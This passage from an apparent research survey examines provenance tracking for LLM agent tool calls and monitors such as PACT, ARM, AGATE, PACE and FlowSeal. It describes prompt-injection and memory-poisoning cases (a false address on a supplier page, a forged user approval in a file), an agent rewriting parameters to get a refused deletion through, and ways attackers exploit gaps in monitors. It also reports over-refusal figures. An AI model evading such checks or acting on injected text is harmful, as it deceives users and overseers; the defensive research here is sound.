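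| The model paraphrased or assembled the value | The page spells out the address in words and the model puts it together | An address that matches no earlier value |
| A summary or memory entry lost its source | A note contains the address but not the page it came from | An entry with no parents |
| An identifier points to no recorded step | The email's record cites step 14, but the log has no step 14 | A failed lookup |
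| Somebody dropped or forged an entry | The system discards old entries to save space | A gap in the numbering or a checksum that doesn't match, but sometimes nothing |
| The model invented the value | The model guesses the address from the company's usual pattern | An address that matches no earlier value |

An address that matches nothing may be one the agent invented or one it assembled from text on the page, so the lack of a match doesn't make the address safe.

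Comparing two independent logs can expose some omissions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGATE* for their own system of the same name, which records and checks tool calls from the software that runs an agent. On the paths that AGATE covered, all 37 runs and 37 tool calls by the agent OpenClaw had counterparts in the host's ledger. However, a malformed identifier had created a record of a run that never took place. AGATE also missed one effect, which occurred about 25 seconds after the tool call had finished and left no entry of its own.

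Checking a log against itself reveals much less. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replayed the stored events from 63 scenarios on each of two platforms, and every replay reproduced the graph that AGATE had built live. But for the 53 scenarios with a known sequence of stages, the record contained only 334 of 376 expected stages on one platform and 328 on the other. Some stages were missing because the policy had refused those steps, and others because of limits on what AGATE could observe, including network traffic.

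Deliberate changes to old entries are easier to detect. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which checks tool calls against a provenance graph and writes its decisions to a hash-chained log. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. It also can't reveal that the newest entries were cut off, because the shorter chain is still valid, unless somebody keeps the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Such protection seems rare, since *From Agent Traces to Trust* found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works it reviewed.

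A forged entry can also arrive as ordinary data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, which they ran without AGATE, an agent had to merge events from an outside file into its session history. The file contained a forged user approval. On both platforms, the agent included the forgery in its request to write to the history. An agent relying on that history in a later task could then find an approval the user never gave. AGATE accepts approvals only as events from the host software, never as text the model has read.

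### How one address loses its history

Suppose the supplier's page lists a false address under the manager's name. The agent saves the address in a note and later uses a tool to summarise its notes. The following week, the user asks for an email to her manager, and the agent takes the address from the summary instead of the contact list.

| Step | Immediate source of the address | All sources so far |
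|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | The web page | The web page |
| The agent saves a note | The page's text | The web page |
| A tool summarises the notes | The note | The web page and the note |
| The agent calls send_email | The summary | The web page, the note and the summary |

A check that looks only one step back finds the summary, which is an ordinary result from one of the user's own tools. If the deployer allows recipients to come from those tools, the check lets the email go to the attacker's address.

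In this version the log is complete and every link is correct, but the check fails because it follows only the last link. If the agent had saved the note without its source, even a check that followed every link would stop at the note.

PACT has two defences against the false address. By default, it rejects an ordinary tool result as a recipient, but a deployer may have raised the summary tool's trust level to USER to make useful lookups work. PACT also attaches a set of origins to each value. The web page stays in the summary's set even if the summary has a higher trust level than the page, so PACT blocks the email if the recipient's contract forbids web pages as a source.

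Fan and colleagues tested the second defence with values that passed through an intermediate tool before reaching a protected call, such as web text that a tool summarised or reformatted before the agent used it to change a system's configuration. Security fell to 80% without cross-step tracking, which shows that the mechanism matters. But the size of the fall depends on how many of the test's attacks passed through an intermediate tool, so it doesn't predict how often a deployed agent would fail. With full tracking, no attack succeeded in 75 further controlled tests with chains of 5, 10 and 20 steps.

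Chinaei's comparison of ARM with a rival checker suggests the same. ARM's graph contains tool calls, their results, individual fields within those results, and refused calls. ARM gives each call the lowest trust level among all the data it depends on, however many steps back. The rival checker accepts an argument if its value appears anywhere in the agent's earlier tool calls, without tracing where that value came from.

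Chinaei tested both on three scenarios:

- An untrusted email asks for a wire transfer. A formatting tool rewrites the text, and the agent sends the result to the finance department. The simpler checker found the formatted text in the history and allowed the email.
- A contact record contains a trusted name and an untrusted email address. The simpler checker found the address in the record and allowed the agent to write to it.
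- A refused call gives the agent information, which it passes on in a later call. The simpler checker had no record of where that information came from.

ARM blocked all three attacks and the simpler checker missed all three. This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the simpler checker lacked, and he says he kept that checker minimal on purpose. ARM's algorithm is also given the list of data behind each call, so the comparison shows what a monitor can do with good links between data and calls, but not whether it can find those links. The second scenario works only if someone has labelled the address field separately from the name.

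The comparison reported no results for harmless tasks, so it does not show how often ARM blocks legitimate calls. ARM's trust rule allows or blocks each call as a whole. With the default threshold, it would block an email to the correct manager because the body summarises an untrusted web page. Fan and colleagues check each argument separately because of this problem.

### When a missing link raises trust

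Losing a link can make a call look more trustworthy than it would with a full record. ARM calculates the trust of a call v as

MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), taken over every piece of data u behind v,

where τ(u) is the trust level of u. If the graph has no data behind v, the formula has nothing to minimise, and ARM gives the call the highest level, the one reserved for the operator's own instructions. This is reasonable for a call that used no outside data. But a call that has lost all its links looks exactly the same. If the record failed to connect the summary to the email, the email would rise from untrusted to fully trusted, at least for this part of ARM's check.

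A similar problem appears in Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, who describe a shared memory for groups of agents. MAP-Graph scores each memory entry between 0 and 1, partly by its ancestry, and gives an entry with no recorded source a source trust of 0.80. With the published constants, a summary whose sources have gone missing would score

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The second factor is the discount for a summary, and the third is the usual reliability of the agent that wrote it. The score is above the 0.60 threshold for ordinary actions but below the 0.85 required for high-risk actions. If the record showed that a source was poisoned, MAP-Graph would also multiply the score by 0.25, reducing it to about 0.17. Losing the record of a poisoned source can therefore make a summary's score four times as high.

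MAP-Graph has a similar gap in its permissions. A new entry is normally open only to readers who can read all its sources, but if the sources have no recorded list of readers, every agent on the task may read it. Microsoft's framework also treats unlabelled tools as trusted. All three systems default to a favourable assumption when part of the record is missing, which the ambiguous verdict is meant to prevent.

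### How memory loses the source

Memory makes breaks in the record of origin more likely because text changes form as an agent stores and reuses it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memory, skills or procedures. It describes a typical route in which text moves from the environment into the prompt and then into memory, a search index, the planner's context and a tool argument. The tool's output may then enter a summary, and the summary may become a rule for later work. At any of these steps, the text can gain authority, last longer or apply more widely.

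In the supplier task, the first note might read, "The supplier's page gives this as the manager's address." A summariser could shorten it to, "This is the manager's address." The shorter note keeps the address but presents the page's claim as fact, so a reader can't tell from the note that the address came from the supplier's page.

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for the stored item to influence a later decision. An agent might be allowed to keep the supplier's address in a note but not to send mail to it. They recommend identifying the step at which the text's role changed, instead of classifying the whole incident as a memory problem or a prompt injection. In the example, the role changed when the tool wrote the summary, several days before anything harmful happened.

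Correcting a faulty note in an agent's memory may not be enough, because a summary of the note and anything based on that summary can survive. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well systems repair these derived entries, or on whether the note's bad influence returns once the agent resumes updating its memory. Without links from the note to the entries derived from it, nobody knows which ones to repair.

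The MAP-Graph paper tested how well intact ancestry records protect against poisoning, using 2,700 synthetic tasks per method. In 450 of them, a poisoned source could influence later memory entries. One comparison system had the same kinds of information about each entry, including its owner, its permitted readers and whether it was itself poisoned, but did not check the entry's parents. Attacks succeeded in 36.44% of the poisoned tasks with this system and in none with MAP-Graph. The rate was 33.56% for an agent with no shared memory, which kept only the current conversation, so checking each entry on its own gave no visible protection against poisoned ancestors.

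Wang and colleagues also tested MAP-Graph with parts disabled. Attack success stayed at zero without the graded trust scores. It rose to 32.89% when MAP-Graph stopped acting on bad ancestors and marking their descendants, and to 34.89% without the final check before each action. Preventing these attacks therefore depended on detecting bad ancestors and acting on them, and the exact trust score mattered little.

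The benchmark supplied the sources' trust and permission fields, and MAP-Graph recorded the ancestry as the agents worked. The researchers ran each method once, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model, and cleared the memory between tasks. The results show how useful a complete ancestry record is, but not how often real agents lose one over weeks of work.

### Rewritten values and legitimate copies

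AGATE tries to recognise data by its content. When an agent reads a file or web page, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text, along with file paths and exact values. It later compares these with what the agent is about to send or write. A match can restore a link missing from the log, but in tests AGATE missed some real links and reported some false ones.

The missed attack came from a mailbox-cleaning task. The agent was allowed to permanently delete mail only if the user had given standing approval, and a memory file falsely claimed that she had. AGATE refused one call because its contents matched registered data. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was simulated, so nobody lost any mail. Even without a clever attacker, a model can cause this kind of break by accident when it retries a failed call in different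 words.

AGATE also refused harmless work. Six of eleven ordinary file-processing scenarios contained refusals, for a total of eight:

- Five occurred when the agent legitimately reused content from a file.
- Two were false matches between filenames.
- One correctly matched a transfer that the policy restricted.

The researchers didn't measure how many of the six tasks failed as a result. The five cases of legitimate reuse are the most informative. AGATE correctly traced the content to the file, but copying it was part of the task, so the error was in the policy and better tracking wouldn't have fixed it.

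Four other false refusals occurred because AGATE scanned the descriptions and justifications that accompany shell commands, and these sometimes repeated text that the agent had just read. Restricting the scan to fields that transmit data eliminated all four.

A system can also lose track of a source because its storage is limited. AGATE keeps at most 20,000 text fingerprints and takes no more than 512 from a single source. At 12 characters each, 512 fingerprints cover at most 6,144 characters, so much of a long page may have none. About 39 long documents would fill the store. After that, each new document pushes out the oldest fingerprints, even ones that recently produced a match. The supplier's page could disappear from the store because the agent had since read many other documents. Zhang and colleagues describe a fairer scheme that reserves space for each source, but their tests didn't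 isolate its effect.

### Influence without copying

Sometimes untrusted text determines whether or when an action happens, even though every argument in the call comes from a trusted source. Suppose the user tells the agent to delete an old price archive once the supplier confirms that the new prices are final. The choice of tool and the archive's path both come from the user. If the supplier's page contains a false confirmation, the agent deletes the archive too early. Checking the arguments doesn't reveal the problem, because the call contains no text from the page.

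The user asked for the deletion here, but not for the new event in the Gemini calendar attack. Even a perfect record of each argument's origin would not be enough to catch either action.

Gallo lists other routes from a request to an effect, including program branches, stored state, queues, databases and timers. A timer can delay the effect by days. If the supplier's page leads the agent to schedule a deletion for Friday, Friday's log may show only a timer going off and a call with clean arguments. The record needs to link the page to the decision to set the timer, and the timer to the deletion.

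*From Agent Traces to Trust* makes a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without being a valid reason for it, so the survey uses different types of link for causes and supporting evidence. An investigator who looked only at the support for the early deletion might find the user's instruction and conclude that nothing was wrong. The causal links would also lead to the supplier's page.

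Chinaei observes that an agent may learn something even from a refused call, which returns no data. A graph that contains only successful calls cannot record this influence. ARM adds each refused call to its graph, links it to the next call, and blocks that next call because the refusal may have influenced it. This rule might have helped in AGATE's mailbox case, where a rewritten call followed a refused one.

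The rule is crude, because ARM can't observe whether the refusal affected the model's decision. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block harmless calls and miss influence that takes several steps to appear. Worse, a single refusal could apparently stop everything the agent tries to do for the rest of the session, because blocking a call creates a new refusal, which the published algorithm links to the next call.

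## Deciding about an action whose origin cannot be established

A check has to return a verdict on every proposed call, including calls whose record is broken. It needs the provenance graph, the call itself and, for each guarded argument, a list of the sources that may determine it and a list of those that may not. The algorithm is short:

```
verdict = PERMIT
for argument in guarded_arguments(call):
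    ends = walk_back(argument, graph)
    if any end is a forbidden source:
        return REFUSE
    if there are no ends, or any end is not an allowed source:
        verdict = AMBIGUOUS
return verdict
```

The function `walk_back` follows the links back from the argument until each chain reaches an identified source or breaks off, then returns the endpoints. If the verdict is ambiguous, the system withholds the call. The table shows the algorithm applied to the supplier email.

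| What the graph shows about the recipient's address | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One unbroken chain to the contact list | Permit |
| A name from the contact list and a domain from the supplier's page | Refuse |
| A name from the contact list and a domain with no recorded origin | Ambiguous |
| One chain to the supplier's page and another that breaks off | Refuse |
| No links at all | Ambiguous |

One forbidden source is enough to reject the argument even if other chains are broken, because nothing in the missing records could undo the supplier's influence on the address. The test for "no ends" is necessary, though it looks redundant. A program that only checks whether every source is allowed will approve an argument with no sources, since any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. ARM's trust formula has the same problem.

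For the most serious sinks, the deployer can guard the decision to make the call in the same way as the call's arguments. In the Gemini calendar attack, that decision traced back to a stranger's invite, so the algorithm would have refused the call to create the new event. This works only if the graph can separate what prompted the decision from everything else the model had read.

### Why finding no path proves little

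The algorithm permits a call only after it has found allowed sources. A simpler check would search for a path from an untrusted source to the call and permit the call if it found none. The two checks often agree when the graph is complete. Under Gallo's condition, every real cause of an effect appears in the graph, so a source with no path to the email did not influence it. If the graph might lack a link, we can't infer this, because the attacker could have used the missing path. A path that the search does find is still evidence of influence if its own links are correct, even when other links are missing.

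*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses path searches and runs into this limit. Its graph has nodes for data, operations, resources such as files, and terminals, which represent effects. When the agent proposes the supplier email, PACE freezes the arguments and compares each one with the values it has recorded. If the address matches a recorded value, PACE links that value's node to the new call, which also connects the call to the value's history. Otherwise, PACE creates a new node for the address, with no history.

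PACE then looks for paths from untrusted data, or from protected data such as passwords, to an unsafe effect. If it finds any, it calculates the lowest-weight set of links to cut. It can't change past calls, so it can cut only the current call's links. Li and colleagues prove that PACE must therefore either block the call or cut every argument link that carries untrusted or protected data. Cutting an argument link means replacing the argument with something unrelated to it, and the deployer has to guarantee that the original argument had no influence on whether the call took place. Deployers can rarely guarantee this when a language model chose the call, so PACE usually blocks it.

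If the model assembles an address that the supplier's page spells out in words, the result has no recorded history, and the search finds no path to cut. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list four kinds of dependence that leave no link in the graph: strings that the model recreates, reads that a tool doesn't declare, outside calls that a tool makes internally, and changes to resources that bypass the monitor. Their main theorem therefore assumes that every link in the real chain appears in the graph before the call runs. PACE's verifier rebuilds the graph and checks the result, but it uses the same graph-building code and labelling rules, so it would miss the same links.

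A separate check in PACE may still catch the assembled address. It turns the user's request into a grant of authority with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, then tests each effect of a call against nine conditions. Text from the model can't extend this authority. If the user typed her manager's address in the request, a different address should fail the test even though the path search found nothing.

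The two checks can be at odds, and Li and colleagues define two configurations that resolve this differently. The certified configuration, PACE-C, refuses a call in any of these cases:

- The operation or one of its arguments has no schema, which is a formal description of what it does.
- The call's effects exceed the user's authority.
- There is an unsafe path and PACE has no workable way to cut it.
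- PACE has changed an argument, and the changed call fails the authority check.

The evaluated configuration, PACE-P, is more lenient. If the path check blocks a call but the authority check approves it, PACE-P can restore the call. It can also release a call that lacks authority or exceeds its budget if the call is low-impact, meaning that it sends nothing out and its effects are reversible and don't persist. PACE-P also applies some predefined repairs without rechecking the result.

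Every experiment in the paper tested PACE-P, so the measured results don't show how the certified design would perform. A practical reason for restoring calls was that the path check produced another form of label creep. In one set of tests, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 guarded calls (88%), and the agent completed no tasks when the path check worked alone.

### Labels for a value of unknown origin

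A system that uses labels must label even a value whose source it doesn't know. The safe choice is the lowest integrity label and the highest confidentiality label.

The reason follows from how labels combine. Let S be the set of sources that might have contributed to a value v. Write τ(s) for how far a source s is trusted and R(s) for the people who may read its data. The labels on v are safe only if

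τ(v) ≤ min τ(s) and R(v) ⊆ ⋂ R(s), taken over every s in S.

If the value's trust level were higher than the minimum over S, at least one possible source would be less trusted than the value, and an attacker who controlled that source could get the value into an argument that should not accept it. If the label allowed a reader outside the intersection, that person might receive data from a source they had no right to see. When S could include any source, the minimum is the lowest trust level, and the intersection is empty, or contains only the user if the agent can read only what she can.

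Existing systems apply these rules to known sources. PACT, the system by Fan and colleagues described earlier, takes the lowest trust level when it combines values. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which applies the equivalent rule to confidentiality, so a summary of two private records cannot be sent out without authorisation for both. When a value's origin is unknown, the same rules must cover sources that nobody can identify.

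Developers can easily treat text of unknown origin as untrusted but forget to restrict who may see it. Suppose the agent copies a paragraph from an old note with no recorded source into the email to the manager. A system that handles the note like a web page would label it untrusted and public. PACT's integrity rule accepts untrusted text in an email body, and public text may go to anyone, so the system would let the agent send the email, even though the paragraph might have come from a contract that only the purchasing team may read.

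The strictest labels aren't always necessary, because a partial record can narrow S. If a complete log shows that the agent had read only the user's request and the contact list when the address first appeared, nothing on the supplier's page can have influenced it. The system can give the address the lower of the two sources' trust levels and allow only readers who may see both sources. To do this, it needs to know everything the model had read, but not how the model produced the address. The label shows which sources could have influenced the address, not whether the address is correct, since the model could have made it up.

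### What existing systems do by default

If a system looks for signs of danger, a missing record makes an action more likely to pass, but if it looks for evidence that supports the action, a missing record leads it to block the action.

PACT is one of the strict systems. It falls back on the less trusted label in doubtful cases and blocks a call when the tool's specification is missing. This caution can also block legitimate calls. In tests with correct origins supplied, PACT stopped every attack regardless of how much information it had about the tools' arguments, but it allowed only 8.3% of legitimate calls when it treated each tool as a single unit. It allowed 58.3% when it applied one threshold to all of a tool's arguments, and 100% when it was given each argument's role.

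PACE treats unknown operations more strictly than unknown values. If its schemas don't cover an operation and the effect might be irreversible, PACE connects the operation to an unsafe terminal, and the certified rules refuse the call. But an argument with no recorded history passes the path check, as the assembled address shows, so only the authority check can block the call.

Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, treats a value as unverifiable if its source is unknown or untrusted, or if the source that the model named doesn't contain it. If an ambiguous action has a new, unverifiable recipient, the language model decides whether to allow it, so an unknown source doesn't lead to automatic refusal. Agent-Sentry never checks the recipient of an action that its first layer, either the classifier or the rules, has already allowed. The rule-based version allows any action that matches none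 of its rules, which favours attacks unlike those the system has seen before.

#### ProvenanceGuard: requiring evidence for the call

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a system that looks for support. ProvenanceGuard is meant to catch honest mistakes, such as an agent that sends Daniel 30 dollars when the user wanted to request 30 dollars from him. Before a tool changes anything outside the agent, ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to check the call in three stages:

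1. **Tool.** The tool's documentation has to be relevant to the step that the agent is trying to complete.
2. **Parameters.** Each value that ought to come from the context needs evidence in the user's request or in an earlier tool result. The value doesn't have to appear word for word. For example, a payment of 1,700 dollars has support if the user owes two months' rent at 850 dollars a month. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as an email body, needs no evidence.
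3. **Interpretation.** The context has to support only one action. If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, paying and declining are both plausible, so ProvenanceGuard stops the call. The model doesn't see the proposed action at this stage, which keeps it from simply finding reasons to agree.

A call that fails any stage gets the verdict "misaligned", and the agent can then ask the user what they meant. The researchers compared this method with a single prompt that asked a model to judge the action directly, and averaged the results over eleven models.

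| Recorded runs | Measure | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 with a mistaken action, mostly after incomplete requests | Wrongly cleared | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| 62 office tasks with a mistaken action | Wrongly cleared | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 34 without a mistake | Stopped | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful office tasks | Stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The 2.1% comes from requests that lacked necessary information, where the interpretation stage is most useful. The office tasks contained a wider mix of mistakes, and the results on them depended heavily on the model. ProvenanceGuard cleared 0.3% of the mistaken runs with Gemini 3 Flash but 51.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With GPT-5, it did slightly worse than the single prompt, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 34 runs without a mistake are too few to show whether it interrupts correct work more often. GPT-5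 also had to reconstruct the agents' plans, which the recorded runs didn't include.

A simpler variant put all the provenance questions into one prompt. It wrongly cleared 14.7% of the runs with incomplete requests and 20.9% of the office runs, so much of the improvement came from requiring evidence. The separate stages mattered more for avoiding needless interruptions, because the one-prompt variant stopped 36.8% of successful office tasks, nearly three times as many as ProvenanceGuard. The full system averaged 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct judgement.

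"Supported" is much weaker than "allowed" here, because any earlier tool result counts as evidence. If the supplier's page lists a false address for the manager, that address counts as supported. The interpretation stage might stop the email if the agent had also looked up the real address, since the context would then contain two possible recipients. She and colleagues explicitly leave attacks out of scope, and a deployer who used ProvenanceGuard to defend against attacks would need to add a rule about which sources may supply which values.

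#### FlowSeal: checking what an unknown recipient would receive

In FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues sort recipients into three groups. Trusted recipients may receive anything, and untrusted recipients may receive nothing. For the third group, whose trustworthiness is uncertain, the decision depends on the content. A program intercepts the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't skip the check, and sends the proposed text and any relevant private records to a separate language model, which must answer "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model never reads the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't use that conversation to influence it.

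FlowSeal is designed to stop leaks that are hard to recognise. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and false statements about someone's health and asks the agent to tidy it up. The agent deletes the false entries, and the outsider learns from the remaining ones what is true. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent with an existing defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal. Across all the tests with FlowSeal, 0–3.3% of items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

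Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unapproved recipient unless the content check wrongly returns "SAFE". The guarantee for unknown recipients therefore depends on a language model classifying the content correctly. The check also works only if someone has registered the private records in advance. If nobody registered a contract, the model has nothing to compare the email with, and the contract's text could pass as harmless.

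FlowSeal doesn't settle the integrity question either. If the supplier's page gives a stranger's address and the email summarises only that public page, FlowSeal allows the email because it contains nothing protected. That email does little harm, but a payment to a stranger's account could pass the same check if the payment details revealed no private record. FlowSeal also excludes prompt injection from its threat model.

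The table compares the defaults. It includes only what each system does when something is missing from its record.

| System | What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | A reliable source for a recipient | Blocks, because the lower trust level fails the check |
| PACE-C | A schema for the operation | Refuses |
| PACE-C | A match for an argument | Finds no path and relies on the authority check |
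| Agent-Sentry | A known source for a new recipient | A language model decides, if the first layer found the action ambiguous |
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based | A rule that fits the action | Allows |
| ProvenanceGuard | Evidence for a value | Blocks |
| FlowSeal | A decision on whether to trust the recipient | A language model checks the content |

The best default depends on the sink. A content check makes sense for an email, where the main danger is disclosure, but is little use for a deletion, which discloses nothing. The system should block payments and deletions by default until someone supplies evidence of the call's origin.

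### Should "ambiguous" be a separate verdict?

A simpler system would label every value of unknown origin untrusted and refuse the call. The immediate result is the same, since neither system sends the email, but what should happen afterwards differs.

If the address came from the supplier's page, more evidence won't help. The system should refuse the call, and someone may want to investigate whether the page is part of an attack. If the record of where the address came from is missing, the agent may only need to look up the manager again in the contact list. Someone told only that the call was "untrusted" can't tell which response is appropriate. Counting the two cases separately also helps the people who run the system. A sudden rise in ambiguous verdicts may mean that a tool has stopped reporting its sources, while a rise in refusals suggests that someone is attacking the agent.

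A third verdict also lets a system reserve its most resource-intensive check for the cases that need it. On the generated tasks, Agent-Sentry's classifier decided 96.1% of actions on its own and sent 3.1% to the language model. The rule-based version sent 31.0%, so the benefit depends on how often the first check can decide without the language model.

Calling the value untrusted can even be too lenient. With that label, the unattributed paragraph from the old note would be allowed in an email body, although it may be confidential. A separate verdict for values of unknown origin makes this problem harder to overlook.

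The argument against a third verdict is that every part of the system must handle it correctly. If a programmer writes "if the verdict is not REFUSE, run the call", every ambiguous call will run. A timeout that releases a call when nobody answers has the same effect. PACE's plan for distributed deployments shows how much care an uncertain state can require. If the system has sent a call but received no receipt, the log marks it UNKNOWN, and later steps must reread the affected resource before using it. An agent that treated UNKNOWN as failure might pay the same bill twice. Li and colleagues specified this procedure but didn't include it in the prototype they tested.

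Attackers may also aim for an ambiguous verdict. If a system refuses actions from known bad sources but lets a language model judge actions whose source is missing, an attacker gains by breaking the provenance record. In Agent-Sentry, for example, the language model may accept a convincing fake invoice. An ambiguous verdict is safe only if the next check is at least as hard to fool as the one that couldn't decide.

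On balance, the separate "ambiguous" verdict is worth having, provided that the program at the sink either runs a call or doesn't, and runs it only on an explicit PERMIT. The reason attached to the verdict should then record whether the call was refused or ambiguous. A mistake there might lead to the wrong follow-up, but it can't cause the email to be sent.

### When withholding is worth the cost

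Withholding every ambiguous call would be expensive if most of them were harmless. A simple calculation shows when it pays. Let p be the chance that an attacker controls the call, L the loss if a bad call runs, and c the cost of holding up a legitimate one. Running the call has an expected cost of pL. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, assuming that it costs nothing to hold up an attack. Withholding is cheaper when

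pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(L + c).

Suppose a delay costs 2 dollars, perhaps a couple of minutes of an employee's time.

| Loss from a bad call | Withhold if the chance of attacker control exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 29% |
| 200 dollars | 1% |
| 10,000 dollars | 0.02% |

A threshold of 0.02% means about one attack in 5,000 calls. Holding up 5,000 legitimate payments at 2 dollars each costs 10,000 dollars, the same as one successful theft. The threshold rises with the cost of delay, and would be about 0.5% for an urgent payment that would incur a 50-dollar late fee.

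Agent-Sentry's classifier uses the same cutoffs for every action. It allows a call if its score is below 0.33 and blocks it if the score is 0.66 or higher. If the score were the true chance of an attack, a cutoff of 0.33 would suit a call whose potential loss was only about twice the cost of a delay, or roughly 4 dollars in this example.

However, the score can't be used directly as p, because Sequeira and colleagues weighted the training data so that attacks and harmless actions counted equally, and attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If one call in 1,000 were an attack, a score of 0.33 would correspond to a chance of about 0.05%, and a score of 0.66 to about 0.19%. The classifier could then allow a 10,000-dollar payment whose risk was more than twice the threshold in the table, and block a 5-dollar purchase whose risk was far below the 29% threshold. Before using such scores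 in the cost rule, a deployer would have to adjust them for the real frequency of attacks and set a separate cutoff for each sink.

A more serious objection is that the attacker can change p. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 ambiguous payments a year, and one of them is an attack that would cost 10,000 dollars. The chance that a given payment is an attack is 0.01%, which is below the threshold, so the rule lets all the payments run. The company loses 10,000 dollars, but withholding all the payments would have cost about 20,000. Then attackers discover that payments with broken records go through, and they carry out ten more attacks of the same size. The company's total loss rises to 110,000 dollars, and its estimate of p stays out of date until someone notices.

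A measured risk can change quickly. Shim and colleagues tested a defence that others had developed through repeated simulated attacks. It consisted of written instructions for the agent to obtain consent before sharing private data. The attacks from that earlier work extracted only 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items, but three new attacks designed around the defence's weaknesses extracted 43.8–75.6%. Anyone who had used the earlier figures to estimate p would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

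The cost rule is therefore more reliable for accidents than for attacks, because a lenient check doesn't make a model lose track of an address more often. For a high-impact action, the deployer should assume that an attacker will find any gap the rule leaves, and withhold every ambiguous call. The deployer can still use the rule for low-impact, reversible actions, but L should cover everything the agent could do before the next independent check. Otherwise an attacker could split a $10,000 theft into 2,000 purchases of $5, each of which the rule would allow.

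## Holding an action back and releasing it safely

Withholding a call leaves the user's task unfinished until someone finds the missing evidence or another way to complete it. There are six ways to proceed.

| Response | When it fits | In the supplier task |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the value again | A source with authority over the argument holds the value, and the system can record the lookup | Look up the manager in the contact list |
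| Ask the user to supply the value | Only the user knows it, or the lookup gives several answers | The user picks or types the address |
| Stage the effect | The system can keep the effect private and discard it later | Hold the email in a queue that the agent can't release |
| Substitute a reversible call | The substitute still helps and sends nothing out | Save a private draft |
| Seek approval | A person can judge the call from what the request shows | The user confirms the address for this one email |
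| Refuse | The record shows a forbidden source, or nothing else has worked | Drop the email and tell the user why |

An agent should usually look the information up again or ask the user first, because either step replaces the missing evidence. Staging an email or saving it as a draft leaves the address unverified, and approval relies on a person's judgement instead of the provenance record.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a well-designed pause "informed abstention". It blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing, and leads to a question for the user, a limited verification step or a handover to a person. The limit on verification matters because an agent that keeps searching until something confirms the address may well return to the attacker's page.

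One study tested whether an instruction in the prompt is enough to make an agent pause before acting. It used 144 simulated office and server-administration scenarios. In 120 of them, acting was unsafe because necessary information, confirmation or authorisation was missing. The other 24 were authorised tasks with nothing missing. With the instruction, GPT-4o blocked 83.3% of the unsafe scenarios, up from 53.3%, but it completed only 4.2% of the authorised tasks (one of 24), down from 79.2%. A check outside the model blocked 90.0% of the unsafe scenarios and let 91.7% of the authorised tasks through. The instruction reduced task completion less in some other models, and three of the seven models tested completed more authorised tasks with it. The external check looked for missing fields and permissions rather than missing provenance, so the results support putting the pause outside the model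 but don't support any particular provenance rule.

### Looking the address up again

Suppose the agent took the manager's address from an old note with no recorded source. The check returns "ambiguous" and names the recipient as the argument without an origin. The system can then repair the call as follows:

1. It freezes the original call and logs the reason for withholding it.
2. It looks up "manager" in the contact list, using the word from the user's request.
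3. It records the result with links to the contact entry and to the request.
4. It builds a new call with the fresh address and discards the old one.
5. It checks the whole new call, including the body.

The recipient's history changes from the first line to the second:

```
recipient <- old note <- (nothing recorded)
recipient <- contact entry <- lookup("manager") <- user's request
```

The new chain is complete and ends at allowed sources, so the verdict is PERMIT. Nobody had to raise the trust of the old address. The system should use the fresh address even if the two look identical, because the old one may contain a lookalike character. If they clearly differ, somebody should find out who wrote the note.

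In the second step, the lookup should be done by ordinary software or by a model that has not read the supplier's page. If a model that has read the page chooses the search term, the page could lead it to look up the finance director instead. The message that tells the agent about the withheld call should also be brief, because a refusal can itself carry information.

If the contact list contains two managers, the user has to choose. She must enter her choice in a field that only she can fill in, rather than have the agent report it. Even then, she might copy the address from the supplier's page, and the record would wrongly list her as the source of the address.

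### Endorsement and declassification

PACT's default settings would still block the repaired call, because they rank a contact-list result below the level required for a recipient. Someone has to decide that the result is good enough for this purpose.

That decision is an endorsement, which deliberately raises a value's integrity label, within limits, after a trusted check. Declassification is the equivalent for confidentiality, and deliberately relaxes, within limits, who may receive a value. Neither implies the other, so confirming that an address belongs to the manager doesn't establish that he may read a paragraph from the purchasing team's contract.

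A safe release covers only one value in one argument of one call, because a later attack could exploit any broader permission. If the user confirms an address for one email and the system marks it as "trusted", the agent could later share a folder with that address without asking.

Fan and colleagues give PACT a certificate for this purpose. It has four parts, written d = (r, s, ρ, τᵐᵃˣ).

| Part | Meaning | For the manager's address |
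|---|---|---|
| r | The check that failed | The recipient's trust level must be at least USER |
| s | The trusted procedure that dealt with the failure | A comparison with the staff directory |
| ρ | The argument roles that the certificate covers | Target |
| τᵐᵃˣ | The highest trust level it can give | USER |

Applying the certificate to a value v creates a new value with the tag

⟨O(v) ∪ {s}, min(τᵐᵃˣ, τ_cert(s)), B(v) \ {r}⟩,

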